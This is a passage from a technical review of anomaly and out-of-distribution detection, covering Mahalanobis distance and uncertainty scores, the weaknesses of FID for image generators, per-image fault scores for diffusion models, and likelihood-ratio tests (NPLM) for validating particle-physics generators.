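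Suppose each item has 1,000 independent features, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference data, and anomalies differ only in one feature, which has a mean of 3. A detector that uses only this feature has an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance sums the squares of all 1,000 features. It averages 1,000 for normal items and 1,009 for anomalies, with a standard deviation of about 45 for both, so the AUROC falls to 0.56. Random variation in the other 999 features hides most of the difference, and nothing in the reference data indicates which feature is the useful one.

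Li and colleagues measured this effect by giving the detector information about the foreign data that it would not normally have. They pooled normal and foreign features, found the directions in which the pooled features varied most, and kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, the newer of the two network designs they tested, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the best directions differed between foreign datasets. With one of the transformers, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist.

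Part of the problem is that Mahalanobis distance magnifies directions in which the reference data hardly varies. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that weights all directions equally, the model fitted the ImageNet features less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better at every step. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, offers an explanation based on different features, which record how a network's embedding shifts when parts of the network are switched off. On average, the 10% of directions with the most variance held 86–94% of the difference between normal and anomalous items. Mahalanobis distance gave 9–27% of its weight to directions that held almost none of that difference.

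How much a detector loses by not knowing the anomaly varies a great deal. In 19 settings with images, documents and other text, Balachandran compared detectors fitted only to reference data with a linear classifier trained on both reference data and anomalies. The classifier's AUROC was 0.87 to 1.00. The gap in AUROC was 0.001 for house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the reference, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for most anomalies closer to the reference. The largest gap was 0.29, for posts from a newsgroup about Mac hardware with other newsgroups as the reference. The second kind of error is therefore real, but fairly small for many anomalies.

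### Hesitation is a different quantity

Many ImageNet photographs could reasonably have several labels, such as one of a desk with a keyboard and a mug on it. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these images and confirmed that classifiers are more uncertain about them. Although these images belong to the reference data, uncertainty scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores failed in the opposite way on striped surfaces from Textures. Classifiers were as confident about these surfaces as about normal photographs, and uncertainty scores detected them at about chance level.

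To see how often such misses occur, the researchers tested 14 networks on all three foreign datasets, with thresholds that flagged 5% of normal images. The most common uncertainty score, the probability of the classifier's top label, missed 66.5% of the foreign images on average. Catching about a third of them is poor for a safety check, but well above the 5% that random flagging would catch.

They also tested a version of the language model BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. At the same false positive rate, uncertainty scores missed 95–96% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions, which is no better than random flagging, and 83–88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. The caption pairs involve the same task as the training data, so BART may well have labelled most of them correctly. If so, the misses would matter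 little to someone who only wants to stop errors.

### Attempted repairs

Li and colleagues combined feature distance with uncertainty by adding the two scores. This helped some networks on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The logits are computed from the features, so they can't add information that the features lack. A combined score can still use information in the features that is missing from the logits. *CORE* (2026), for example, combines the classifier's confidence with a score for the part of the features that does not affect the logits.

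Another fix, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain about a broad set of foreign examples that stand in for unknown anomalies. For text, *AP-OOD* (2026) similarly takes its stand-in examples from C4, a large collection of web pages. When Li and colleagues tried outlier exposure on a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved the detection of most new kinds of image, but not of handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the classes the network knew. This is a bad tradeoff if the network needs to classify a blurry photograph of a truck, not just flag it.

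Giving the classifier an extra class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. A network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much the predictions of plausible models differ, on the theory that they should differ most on unfamiliar items. Li and colleagues object that these differences shrink as the reference data grow, while anomalies remain just as possible. They trained a Bayesian output layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting anomalies as the data grew. The result may not apply to ensembles of whole networks. Enough data will determine the weights of a single linear layer, but large networks can make the same predictions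 on every reference image and still differ on other images.

Using larger models is the most successful fix. Li and colleagues agree that it helps, but found that even the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained on internet-scale data without class labels, left an irreducible error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best practical detector also performed well below the oracle. Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining may also come from familiarity with the anomalies, because several of the best classifiers had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD was taken.

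*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports better results from applying plain Mahalanobis distance to DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The paper used a 200-category version of ImageNet as the reference and took the foreign images from SSB-hard and NINCO, two sets chosen to be hard.

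| DINOv3 model | AUROC, SSB-hard | AUROC, NINCO |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.908 |

A more elaborate detector based on a diffusion model did about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the large model, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice of detector. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) makes a small change to the formula, rescaling every feature vector to the same length, and this consistently improved detection across many ImageNet networks. The errors that Li and colleagues describe remain, but these results suggest that their size depends heavily on the network and that they are shrinking.

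### Replies to the argument

A detector can be useful even if it measures something slightly different from whether an item is out-of-distribution. Exactness is too strict a standard because, as *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes, no method can detect OOD items perfectly when the two distributions overlap. A detector can also be bad at finding foreign items but good at finding predictions with large errors, which is more useful. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, some detectors had an average AUROC close to chance. Yet for every detector reported, withholding the predictions with the highest anomaly scores reduced the error more than withholding random ones in most settings (69% for the weakest detector).

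If a detector keeps flagging acceptable outputs of some unusual kind, an evaluator can also add examples of that kind to the reference, but the detector may then stop flagging anything similar. Balachandran found an accidental case of this in a test on scanned documents, where the data used to fit the detector included memos, the "anomalous" class. The AUROC was 0.326, so the detector usually rated memos as more normal than the held-out normal documents. Removing the memos and retraining the network raised the AUROC to 0.911.

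Testing a batch of outputs is the most direct reply to the argument. A two-sample test does check whether outputs come from a different distribution, and the batch provides evidence about the numerator of the density ratio. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend such ratios as a principled method and not just a patch for the failures of likelihood. Grosso and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' argument as a reason to use a batch test, and try their own test on the striped textures.

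In the example with 1,000 features, suppose all 100 of an evaluator's outputs are anomalous. The average of the shifted feature is then 3, with a standard error of 0.1, so it stands out even in a search through all 1,000 features. If only 1% of 10,000 outputs are anomalous, the average is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.01. That is three standard errors from zero, and about three of the 999 unaffected features will be at least as far from zero by chance. A batch test therefore solves the problem of the unknown direction only when the batch contains enough anomalies and the features capture how they differ from normal outputs.

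### Embeddings and activations of generative models

The title and abstract of *Position* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, cover only supervised classifiers. The first premise is much weaker for a language model. To predict the next token in all kinds of text, a model has to represent topic, style, language and much else, so it is less likely to discard whatever makes a text unfamiliar.

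Barkley and colleagues' results fit this. They averaged the activations of Qwen3 language models over each text and measured the Mahalanobis distance from the reference. On CLINC150, which tests whether a detector can spot requests an assistant was not designed to handle, the AUROC rose from 0.856 with the smallest model to 0.903 with the largest. BERT, a much older model, reached 0.791. On a benchmark that used film reviews as the reference and other kinds of text as anomalies, BERT did slightly better than all three Qwen3 models. These tests used text written by people, and a model's faulty outputs may resemble its good ones more closely than unfamiliar requests resemble familiar ones.

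The problem of the unknown direction does carry over, and richer representations may make it worse. The largest Qwen3 model in the study has 2,560 activations per token at the layer used, and most of them are probably irrelevant to any particular fault. As with perplexity, averaging over a text dilutes a fault that affects only a few words.

Embedding-based checks can fail almost entirely to distinguish true answers from false ones. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that such checks easily detected artificial hallucinations made by swapping answers between questions, but their false positive rate reached 100% on real hallucinations, which shared the style and topic of accurate answers.

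Uncertainty has the same ambiguity in a language model as in a classifier. A model may have high uncertainty about the next word because a story could continue in many ways, and it may assign high probability to a false date.

When a representation captures more differences, it is also harder to specify which ones should count. Li and colleagues imagine a reference with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a model of how often each breed appears will treat a typical dog as 100 times more anomalous than a typical cat. That doesn't help someone looking for animals that are neither. A model that records only "dog" or "cat" would be better, but choosing it requires some idea of what the anomalies will be.

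## Faulty generated images that standard quality scores let through

The usual score for an image generator, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), also depends on what a classifier has learned to represent. An evaluator passes real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and records 2,048 features for each image. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the real features ($r$) with those of the generated features ($g$):

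$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score 0 however else they differ.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real values follow a standard normal distribution, and a generator reproduces it perfectly except that it replaces 1 value in 1,000 with the value 5. This is a gross fault, because real values exceed 5 only about three times in ten million. But the mean moves only to 0.005 and the standard deviation to about 1.012, so the squared distance is about 0.00017, the same as if the generator had only added 0.013 to every value. This is less than the average score of about 0.0003 that a flawless sample of 5,000 values would get from sampling error alone. Anyone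 who looked through a faulty sample of that size would find about five 5s.

A generator can have a Fréchet distance of 0 even when its outputs are distributed very differently from the real data. If the real data followed a standard normal distribution, a generator that returned only −1 and 1, equally often, would match its mean and standard deviation exactly. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh et al., 2026) gives a two-dimensional example in which the corners of two different pentagons have a Fréchet distance of 0.

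### FID and human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with the judgement of more than 1,000 paid participants. Participants viewed images one at a time from 41 generators trained on four datasets and judged whether each was real. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the datasets and did about as well as the best of the other models on the fourth, which contained faces. Yet FID often gave better scores to generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older design in which a generator is trained against a network trained to detect its fakes.

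The embedding seems to be the main cause of the disagreement between FID and people. On photographs of faces, the regions that most affected FID were typically not part of the face. Changing the distance formula made little difference to the rankings, but replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 removed most of the disagreement. Stein and colleagues also checked whether FID was rewarding GANs for more varied images, but variety did not explain the disagreement.

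FID is still the standard in 2026, according to *MIND* (2026) and *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026). Evaluators also use the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, and scores based on the maximum mean discrepancy. Each gives one number for a whole set of images, and that number also depends on the size of the set. When Vashist and colleagues scored real ImageNet training images against the full training set, they got an FID of 4.13 with 10,000 images and 0.85 with 50,000.

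On ImageNet, the best generators now have lower FIDs than real photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report that 50,000 real validation images score 1.68. They reached 0.72 by training generators directly to reduce FID. People still preferred the real photographs to images from the strongest generator in the study.

Yang and colleagues propose a score averaged over six embeddings and scaled so that real validation images score 1. Training one generator on features from SigLIP2, a newer image network, worsened its FID from 3.31 to 7.71 but improved its six-embedding score from 13.70 to 5.85 and made its pictures look better. The new score is harder to do well on, but developers can train on it too. The strongest generator's score of 1.89 probably overstates its quality, because its training objective included three of the six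 embeddings.

The score can miss visible faults even with a better embedding. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that networks trained for recognition learn to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice, and that versions of FID based on newer networks have the same problem. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) divides the Fréchet distance into exact shares for different directions in feature space. An evaluator can use these shares to see what kind of difference raised the score, but the method doesn't assign shares to individual images.

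The most direct evidence of these faults comes from counting fingers. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on 5,050 photographs of hands, all with five fingers. "Hallucination" is the usual term in this literature for a generated image that could not have come from the training distribution. One network set aside generated hands too blurred or deformed to count, and another counted the fingers on the rest.

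| Model and denoising steps | FID | Wrong number of fingers | Blurred or deformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 25 steps | 29.86 | 12.95% | 18.06% |
| Original, 50 steps | 26.43 | 13.85% | 12.51% |
| Original, 100 steps | 25.21 | 14.55% | 10.63% |
| Modified, 100 steps | 34.68 | 10.51% | 2.29% |

With more steps, FID improved and fewer hands were blurred or deformed, but more had the wrong number of fingers. The modified model, which learned to generate an outline mask together with each hand, made about half as many faulty hands as the original but had a much worse FID. The pattern was similar in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a large public model, where FID correlated strongly with blurred or deformed hands but only weakly with wrong finger counts.

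### Scores for single images

An evaluator needs a score for each image to find the faulty hands. Hwang, Lee and Lee (2023), in *Anomaly Score*, measure how an image's features respond to small changes in its pixels. They use this instead of the distance between features, which they argue is not enough because a real photograph can be as far from another real photograph as from a corrupted copy of itself.

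- *Complexity* measures how much the path of the features bends. The researchers add the same faint random noise to the image ten times in a row and average the angle between successive movements of the features. If the features move in a straight line, complexity is zero.
- *Vulnerability* measures how easily the features can be pushed away. The researchers alter the image in ten tiny steps, each chosen to change the features as much as possible, and measure how far the features end up from where they started.

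Real images tend to have higher complexity and lower vulnerability. With DINOv2 features, average complexity was 0.034 for ImageNet photographs and 0.010 for images from one generator, and average vulnerability was 8.1 and 12.9. The anomaly score of a single image $x$ is the ratio of the two:

$$\text{AS-i}(x)=\frac{V(x)}{C(x)}$$

This formula contains no reference images. The nominal reference matters only when an evaluator decides how high a score is too high.

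Hwang and colleagues tested the score on 100 generated faces, 20 at each of five levels. Fourteen people judged whether each face looked natural, and the majority decided.

| Level of the anomaly score | Share of faces judged natural |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 75% |
| About 300 | 50% |
| About 600 | 40% |
| About 900 | 30% |
| Highest | 25% |

Faces with higher scores were clearly more likely to look unnatural, but a quarter of those with the highest scores looked natural and a quarter of those with the lowest looked unnatural. If faces at the same score level count as ties, these figures give an AUROC of about 0.69 for detecting unnatural faces. The test oversampled very high and very low scores, so the AUROC on ordinary output could well be lower.

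One way to score a whole generator is to compare the joint distribution of complexity and vulnerability in its images with that in real images. In Stein and colleagues' human data, the difference between the two distributions correlated at −0.81 with how often people mistook generated images for real ones, compared with −0.54 for the Fréchet distance on the same DINOv2 features.

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, return to distances, but describe each image by its neighbourhood. They embed the images with three networks: DINOv2; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and ViT-MSN, which learned from partly hidden images. In each embedding, they draw a ball around every reference image, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the reference images. Each test image gets a similar ball that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the test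 images. They then record four numbers for a test image:

- whether it lies inside any reference image's ball (precision);
- how many reference balls it lies inside, divided by $k$ times the number of reference images (density);
- what share of the reference images lie inside its own ball (recall);
- whether its own ball contains any reference image at all (coverage).

The three embeddings give twelve numbers per image. Forte computes these numbers for held-out real images, fits a density model to them, and flags test images whose numbers are improbable under that model. The score is again a likelihood, but of twelve summary numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, Forte detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.98 or higher for all three density models tried, compared with 0.065 for the likelihood of the pixels under a Glow model.

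Ganguly and colleagues also tested Forte on pictures of golden retrievers made by Stable Diffusion 2.0. Some began as real photographs, which the generator altered by a set amount. The AUROC was 0.68 for slight alterations (a strength of 0.3) and 0.98 both for alterations at full strength and for pictures generated from the breed's name alone. These results show that Forte can recognize generated images, but not that it can find faulty ones, because the test counts both a flawless retriever and one with five legs as anomalies. To find faulty images, an evaluator would need a reference set of sound generated images, and Forte's performance might then be quite different.

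An image's Forte score can also change with the other images in the test set, since recall and coverage depend on them. The balls may be another weakness. Vashist and colleagues added increasing noise to the encoded versions of 5,000 web images until the distortion was obvious. With DINOv2 features, average precision stayed at 1.00 and recall never fell below 1.00, even at the highest noise level. But the average distance from a distorted image to its nearest real one rose steadily, from 31.4 to 35.0.

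Distorted images can pass easily in this experiment because the reference set contains the undistorted originals, each with a ball around it. Forte uses two more embeddings and a density model, so it might detect some of what the averages missed. Still, testing only whether an image lies inside a ball discards information about how far it is from the center.

### Faults between the modes of the training data

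The methods so far use only the finished image, but with a diffusion model, an evaluator can also examine the steps that produced it. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) traces some faults to the model blending separate clusters, or modes, in the training data.

Their simplest dataset consists of 50,000 one-dimensional points from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The point 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest centres, so the training data contain nothing close to it. Yet when the researchers drew 100 million samples from a diffusion model trained on these points, some fell in the gaps. Fewer did so when the model had more training data, and fewer fell between the second and third curves when the third curve's centre was moved from 3 to 4. In a two-dimensional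 grid of 25 clusters, the model blended only nearest neighbours.

Samples fall in the gaps because the diffusion model only approximates the score function, the gradient of the log-density, which it follows as it removes noise. (This is unrelated to an anomaly score.) For the three bell curves, the true score function is about −180 at 1.45, which pushes a point down towards 1, and about +180 at 1.55, which pushes it up towards 2. A neural network learns a smoother curve in place of this jump, so the push is too weak around 1.5 and some samples get stuck there. When the researchers used the true score function instead of the learned one, no samples fell in the gaps.

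Each image in the next dataset had three columns, with a triangle possible in the first, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third. Each shape appeared with a probability of one half, and never twice in an image. About 5% of the generated images contained two of the same shape. Here the blending happened in the network's internal representation, where images with two squares lay between those with a square at the top and those with one at the bottom.

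A sample caught between modes tends to keep changing late in the process, and Aithal and colleagues use this to detect it. At each step $t$, the model has a current prediction of the finished image, $\hat x_0^{(t)}$. Their anomaly score is the variance of this prediction over a chosen range of steps:

$$\text{Hal}(x)=\frac{1}{|T_2-T_1|}\sum_{t=T_1}^{T_2}\left(\hat x_0^{(t)}-\overline{\hat x_0}\right)^2$$

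Here $\overline{\hat x_0}$ is the average prediction over those steps. Discarding samples with a high variance gave these results:

| Data | Faulty samples removed | Sound samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three bell curves | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For the shapes, the filter would reduce the share of faulty images from 5% to about 0.3%, but about half of the images it discarded would be sound. The best range of steps was the last 15 or 20 for the bell curves and the grid, but steps 850 to 700 of 1,000, counting down, for the shapes. An evaluator with a new model would therefore need some labelled faults to choose the range.

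A model trained on 5,000 photographs generated the hands. The result is based on about 130 generated images that the researchers labelled manually, 40 of which had missing or extra fingers. A filter that removed 80% of the faulty hands and 19% of the sound ones would lower the faulty share from 31% to about 10%. But if only one image in 1,000 were faulty, the same filter would discard nearly a fifth of all images, and only about 0.4% of those discarded would be faulty.

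### Evidence from larger models

All of these were small models that the researchers trained for the purpose. Later work partly supports the explanation. In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026), Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues added a training penalty that makes the learned score function less smooth. The share of invalid images fell from 22.4% to 2.3% in a model that generates playing cards, which fits the explanation. In a different type of diffusion model trained on hands, it fell only from 19.7% to 16.5%.

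Aithal and colleagues found less blending of modes when the diffusion process had more steps, but Fu and colleagues' results on hand images were mixed. Going from 25 to 100 steps with a fast sampler increased the share of images with a wrong number of fingers, although the standard 1,000-step process gave the lowest share, 10.75%. Fu and colleagues found similar trends in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which shows that a large model makes the same kind of mistake but does not establish that blended modes are the cause.

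The variance score has spread to larger systems, and *When to Lock Attention* (2026) uses it in video diffusion models. It is harder to establish whether high variance reliably indicates a fault in such a model, partly because a blend can be intentional. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) notes that people sometimes steer a diffusion model towards combinations of attributes that its training data lack.

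The larger obstacle is the lack of labels. A program can check whether a generated chessboard shows a legal position, but no comparable check exists for ordinary photographs. Bhosale and colleagues had no explicit fault detector for ImageNet and relied on FID and on precision and recall computed with nearest-neighbour balls, the kind of measure that Vashist and colleagues found insensitive to visible distortion. They describe reliably detecting such faults in natural images as an open problem.

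## Testing a particle-physics generator against its simulator

Particle physicists can test a generative model more strictly than most people who work with images, because a trusted simulator supplies their reference data. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), they simulate proton collisions in stages. One program calculates which particles leave the collision, and another tracks them through the detector. Other programs convert the deposited energy into electronic signals and reconstruct the particles from those signals, as they do for real data.

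All this takes about 20 seconds of computing per collision, according to Vaselli, Cattafesta and colleagues (2024) in *End-to-end simulation of particle physics events with Flow Matching and generator Oversampling*, and the LHC experiments need billions of simulated collisions. According to *JetFlow* (2022), simulation took about half of the computing budget of CMS, one of the main LHC detectors. A generative model can learn to go directly from the outgoing particles to the reconstructed result. Vaselli and colleagues estimate that even a fairly slow one would simulate 125 times as many collisions per day on the same hardware, provided the list of outgoing particles already exists. If producing that list also takes 20 seconds, the model only doubles the output.

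Physicists use simulated collisions to work out what they should see if nothing new is happening, so an error in the generator can be mistaken for new physics. Suppose that 1% of a million collisions should fall in some high-energy region. That is 10,000 collisions, give or take about 100. If a generator puts 5% too few there, it predicts 9,500, and ordinary data will exceed the prediction by about five standard deviations, the usual threshold for announcing a discovery. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) point out in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* that the error matters much less when a later step checks the model's output exactly. A bad model then wastes computing time but doesn't lead to a false claim.

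### Learning the likelihood ratio

The New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM) is a two-sample test that physicists designed to search real collision data for departures from simulation. Cappelli and colleagues use it to validate generators by replacing the real data with generated data.

The test starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the reference density $p$ and an alternative density $q$ are both fully specified, the lemma says that no test with the same false positive rate has more power than one based on their likelihood ratio. An evaluator usually has samples from the generator but no formula for how it goes wrong, so NPLM learns the alternative from the samples. It writes the generated density as

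$$q(x)=e^{f(x)}\,p(x)$$

The function $f$ is zero where the two densities agree, positive where the generator produces too much, and negative where it produces too little.

A classifier can learn $f$ by trying to tell generated points from reference points. With a logistic loss, and with weights that make the two samples count equally, the average loss at a point $x$ is proportional to

$$p(x)\log\left(1+e^{f(x)}\right)+q(x)\log\left(1+e^{-f(x)}\right)$$

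Setting the derivative with respect to $f(x)$ to zero gives $e^{f(x)}=q(x)/p(x)$, so the best classifier recovers the ratio that the lemma requires. Cappelli and colleagues use a version in which $f$ is a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps, or kernels, centred on randomly chosen data points, with a penalty that keeps the weights from growing too large.

The next step is to turn $f$ into a single number. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025), in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine*, derive it by treating the number of points as random too, with a Poisson distribution. If the reference predicts $n_p$ points and the alternative predicts $n_q$, the log-likelihood ratio for the generated sample $D$ is

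$$\sum_{x\in D}\log\frac{n_q\,q(x)}{n_p\,p(x)}-(n_q-n_p)$$

The counts can be absorbed into $f$, and averaging $n_p e^{f(x)}$ over the reference sample $R$ gives an estimate of $n_q$. With $N_D$ generated points, $N_R$ reference points and $n_p$ set to $N_D$, twice the log-likelihood ratio is

$$t=2\left[\sum_{x\in D}f(x)-\frac{N_D}{N_R}\sum_{x\in R}\left(e^{f(x)}-1\right)\right]$$

The second sum stops the classifier from raising $t$ by simply making $f$ large everywhere.

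If a generator's error stays the same, $t$ grows with the number of points generated. Suppose we record only whether each point falls in the tail of a distribution, and 10% of reference points and 120 of 1,000 generated points do. Then $f$ is log(0.12/0.10) = 0.182 in the tail and log(0.88/0.90) = −0.022 elsewhere. The terms of the second sum cancel, and $t$ is about 4.2. A correct generator would give a value at least this high about 4% of the time. With 1,200 of 10,000 generated points in the tail, the error is the same but $t$ is 42, which a correct generator would reach about once in ten billion attempts.

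In practice, NPLM computes $t$ on the same data it used to learn $f$. The classifier always fits some chance pattern in that data, so even a perfect generator gets a positive score. Calibration therefore requires retraining the classifier on each fresh reference sample. In one four-dimensional experiment, $t$ averaged about 98 on these reference samples, with a standard deviation of about 14, so only a value well above that range would be evidence against a generator.

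Evaluators also choose the classifier's settings using reference data alone, so that they can't adjust the test to a fault they have already seen. They commonly set the kernel width to the 90th percentile of the distances between reference points. This choice still favours some faults over others. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (Amram, Letizia and Kuusela, 2026) explains that narrow kernels are better at finding narrow peaks and wide ones at finding broad excesses, and that no test can have power against every alternative. SparKer, a test that uses an ensemble of local kernels, targets rare anomalies.

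Grossi and colleagues measured how much sensitivity a test loses when the alternative is unknown. They distorted a 20-dimensional Gaussian by increasing amounts and recorded the smallest distortion each test could detect with 20,000 points per sample. The smallest detectable shift in the mean was about 0.054 for NPLM, 0.070 for the next best practical test, and 0.011 for the exact likelihood ratio, which requires knowing both densities. NPLM had a larger advantage when the distortion weakened the correlations between variables. It detected a distortion of 0.0027, compared with 0.0075 for the Fréchet distance and 0.052 for the maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel test that also works on text. A test that checks each variable separately can't detect such a change. NPLM was slower, taking 4.4 seconds per evaluation, while the other tests took less than a quarter of a second.

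### More training data and more dimensions

Cappelli and colleagues first tried NPLM on generators whose correct output they knew exactly. The true distributions were mixtures of three Gaussians in 4, 8, 20 or 30 dimensions. For each one, they trained three normalizing flows, on 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000 points, and tested batches of generated points against 100,000 reference points. These are the median Z-scores:

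| Training points | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.88 | 8.88 | 14.46 | 14.97 |
| 200,000 | 4.79 | 9.90 | 6.45 | 7.32 |
| 500,000 | 1.93 | 3.01 | 2.07 | 3.06 |

More training data generally made the generators harder to tell from the truth. The exception was the eight-dimensional case, where the model trained on 200,000 points did slightly worse than the one trained on 100,000. Each cell of the table represents only one model, so this could be due to chance variation in training.

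The score also varies from batch to batch. For the best four-dimensional model, the middle 68% of scores ranged from 0.94 to 2.95, which correspond to p-values of about 0.17 and 0.002. An evaluator who tested this model only once could find nothing wrong or reject it, depending on the batch.

### What a pass is worth

The score of 1.93 in the table is for batches of 10,000 points. The same model's score rises from 0.39 at 5,000 points to 5.93 at 40,000. Cappelli and colleagues suggest using this dependence on batch size to set a limit on how many points a generator can produce before its faults become apparent. For this model, the median score stays below 1 for batches of up to about 7,000 points and below 3 for batches of up to about 15,000.

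A claim that a generator is "validated" should therefore specify a number of points and a test. Physicists don't yet have a common standard for this, but *VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) introduces a series of articles that aims to establish one. The limit on the number of points also applies only to tests no more sensitive than the one used. An analysis that concentrates on a single region where the generator is wrong may be affected by the error with far fewer points. For this reason, Badaracco and colleagues argue that a validation test should be at least as powerful as the analysis that will use the generated data.

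Better engineering can raise the limit but can't remove it. Even if a model has exactly the right form, it has to estimate its parameters from a finite training sample. With $P$ parameters and $N_{\text{train}}$ training points, Badaracco and colleagues show that the expected KL divergence between the truth and the fitted model is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right]\approx\frac{P}{2N_{\text{train}}}$$

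This is also roughly how much each test point adds, on average, to the log-likelihood ratio. The best possible test can detect the error once the total reaches about 1, which takes about $N_{\text{train}}/P$ test points. Practical tests usually need more points. In the simplest example, a normal distribution with a fitted mean and standard deviation, the test eventually rejected the fit once there were more test points than training points, although the model's only flaw was that it had been fitted to a finite sample.

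Badaracco and colleagues respond by relaxing the null hypothesis, so that the data may follow any model within the statistical error of the fit rather than exactly the fitted one. They calibrate the test by repeatedly drawing new training sets from the fitted model and refitting. In a two-dimensional example with 100,000 training points, the ordinary test rejected the fit almost every time at 100,000 test points, while the new one still behaved correctly at 200,000. With simulated particle data in four dimensions, the ordinary test began to fail before 10,000 test points, while the new one worked up to 20,000.

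This is a fairer test of whether a model is as good as its training data allow, but a model can pass it and still be too inaccurate for a particular measurement. Physicists have to include the fit error as an uncertainty in the final analysis. The method also depends on low-dimensional Gaussian mixtures, for which that error is easy to calculate. An ensemble of normalizing flows worked less well because it did not capture enough of the error.

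### Swapping the reference and the test sample

An evaluator can also use the generator's output as the reference and test real data against it. This is convenient when real data are scarce, since the generator can supply an almost unlimited reference sample. However, the evaluator has to repeat the calibration for every generator, whereas a calibration on real data works for all of them.

In the Gaussian experiments, using the generator instead of real data as the reference lowered the median score of all twelve models. The four trained on 500,000 points scored between 0.87 and 1.78, compared with 1.93 to 3.06 before. An evaluator who required a score below 2 would reject three of them with real data as the reference and none with the generator.

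Stray points from a generator count for less after the swap. Suppose, for example, that 1% of generated points land in a region that contains only 0.01% of real points. With real data as the reference, a batch of 10,000 generated points has 100 points in that region, compared with an expected 1. After the swap, with generated data as the reference, a batch of 10,000 real points has 1 point there, compared with an expected 100. Both are strong evidence of a fault, but on average each generated point adds 0.036 to the log-likelihood ratio in the first test, while each real point adds only 0.009 in the second.

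The same calculation favours the swapped test if the generator leaves something out. If 1% of real points fall in a region where the generator almost never produces points, those real points stand out strongly against the generator's output. Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026), in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, note that GANs are prone to covering only part of a distribution, so it seems worth running the test both ways for a GAN.

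### FlowSim

Vaselli and colleagues built FlowSim, a generator that simulates jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. It describes each jet by 16 variables, such as its mass, momentum and number of particles. They trained it on 500,000 jets and found that its output agreed well with the simulator's, both in the distributions of individual variables and in the correlations between them. Two of the variables are scores that help identify which type of quark produced a jet. The accuracy of these scores differed between FlowSim and the simulator by less than LHC simulations typically differ from real data.

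Cappelli and colleagues then tested FlowSim with NPLM, using a million simulated jets as the reference:

| Jets in the batch | Median Z-score, simulator as reference | Median Z-score, FlowSim as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 50,000 | 3.82 | 3.52 |
| 100,000 | 7.08 | 6.47 |
| 200,000 | 11.82 | 11.15 |

The score passes 3 at roughly 40,000 jets. That is a small number for FlowSim, which is built for speed and can generate several thousand jets per second, producing that many in well under a minute. The choice of reference made little difference here.

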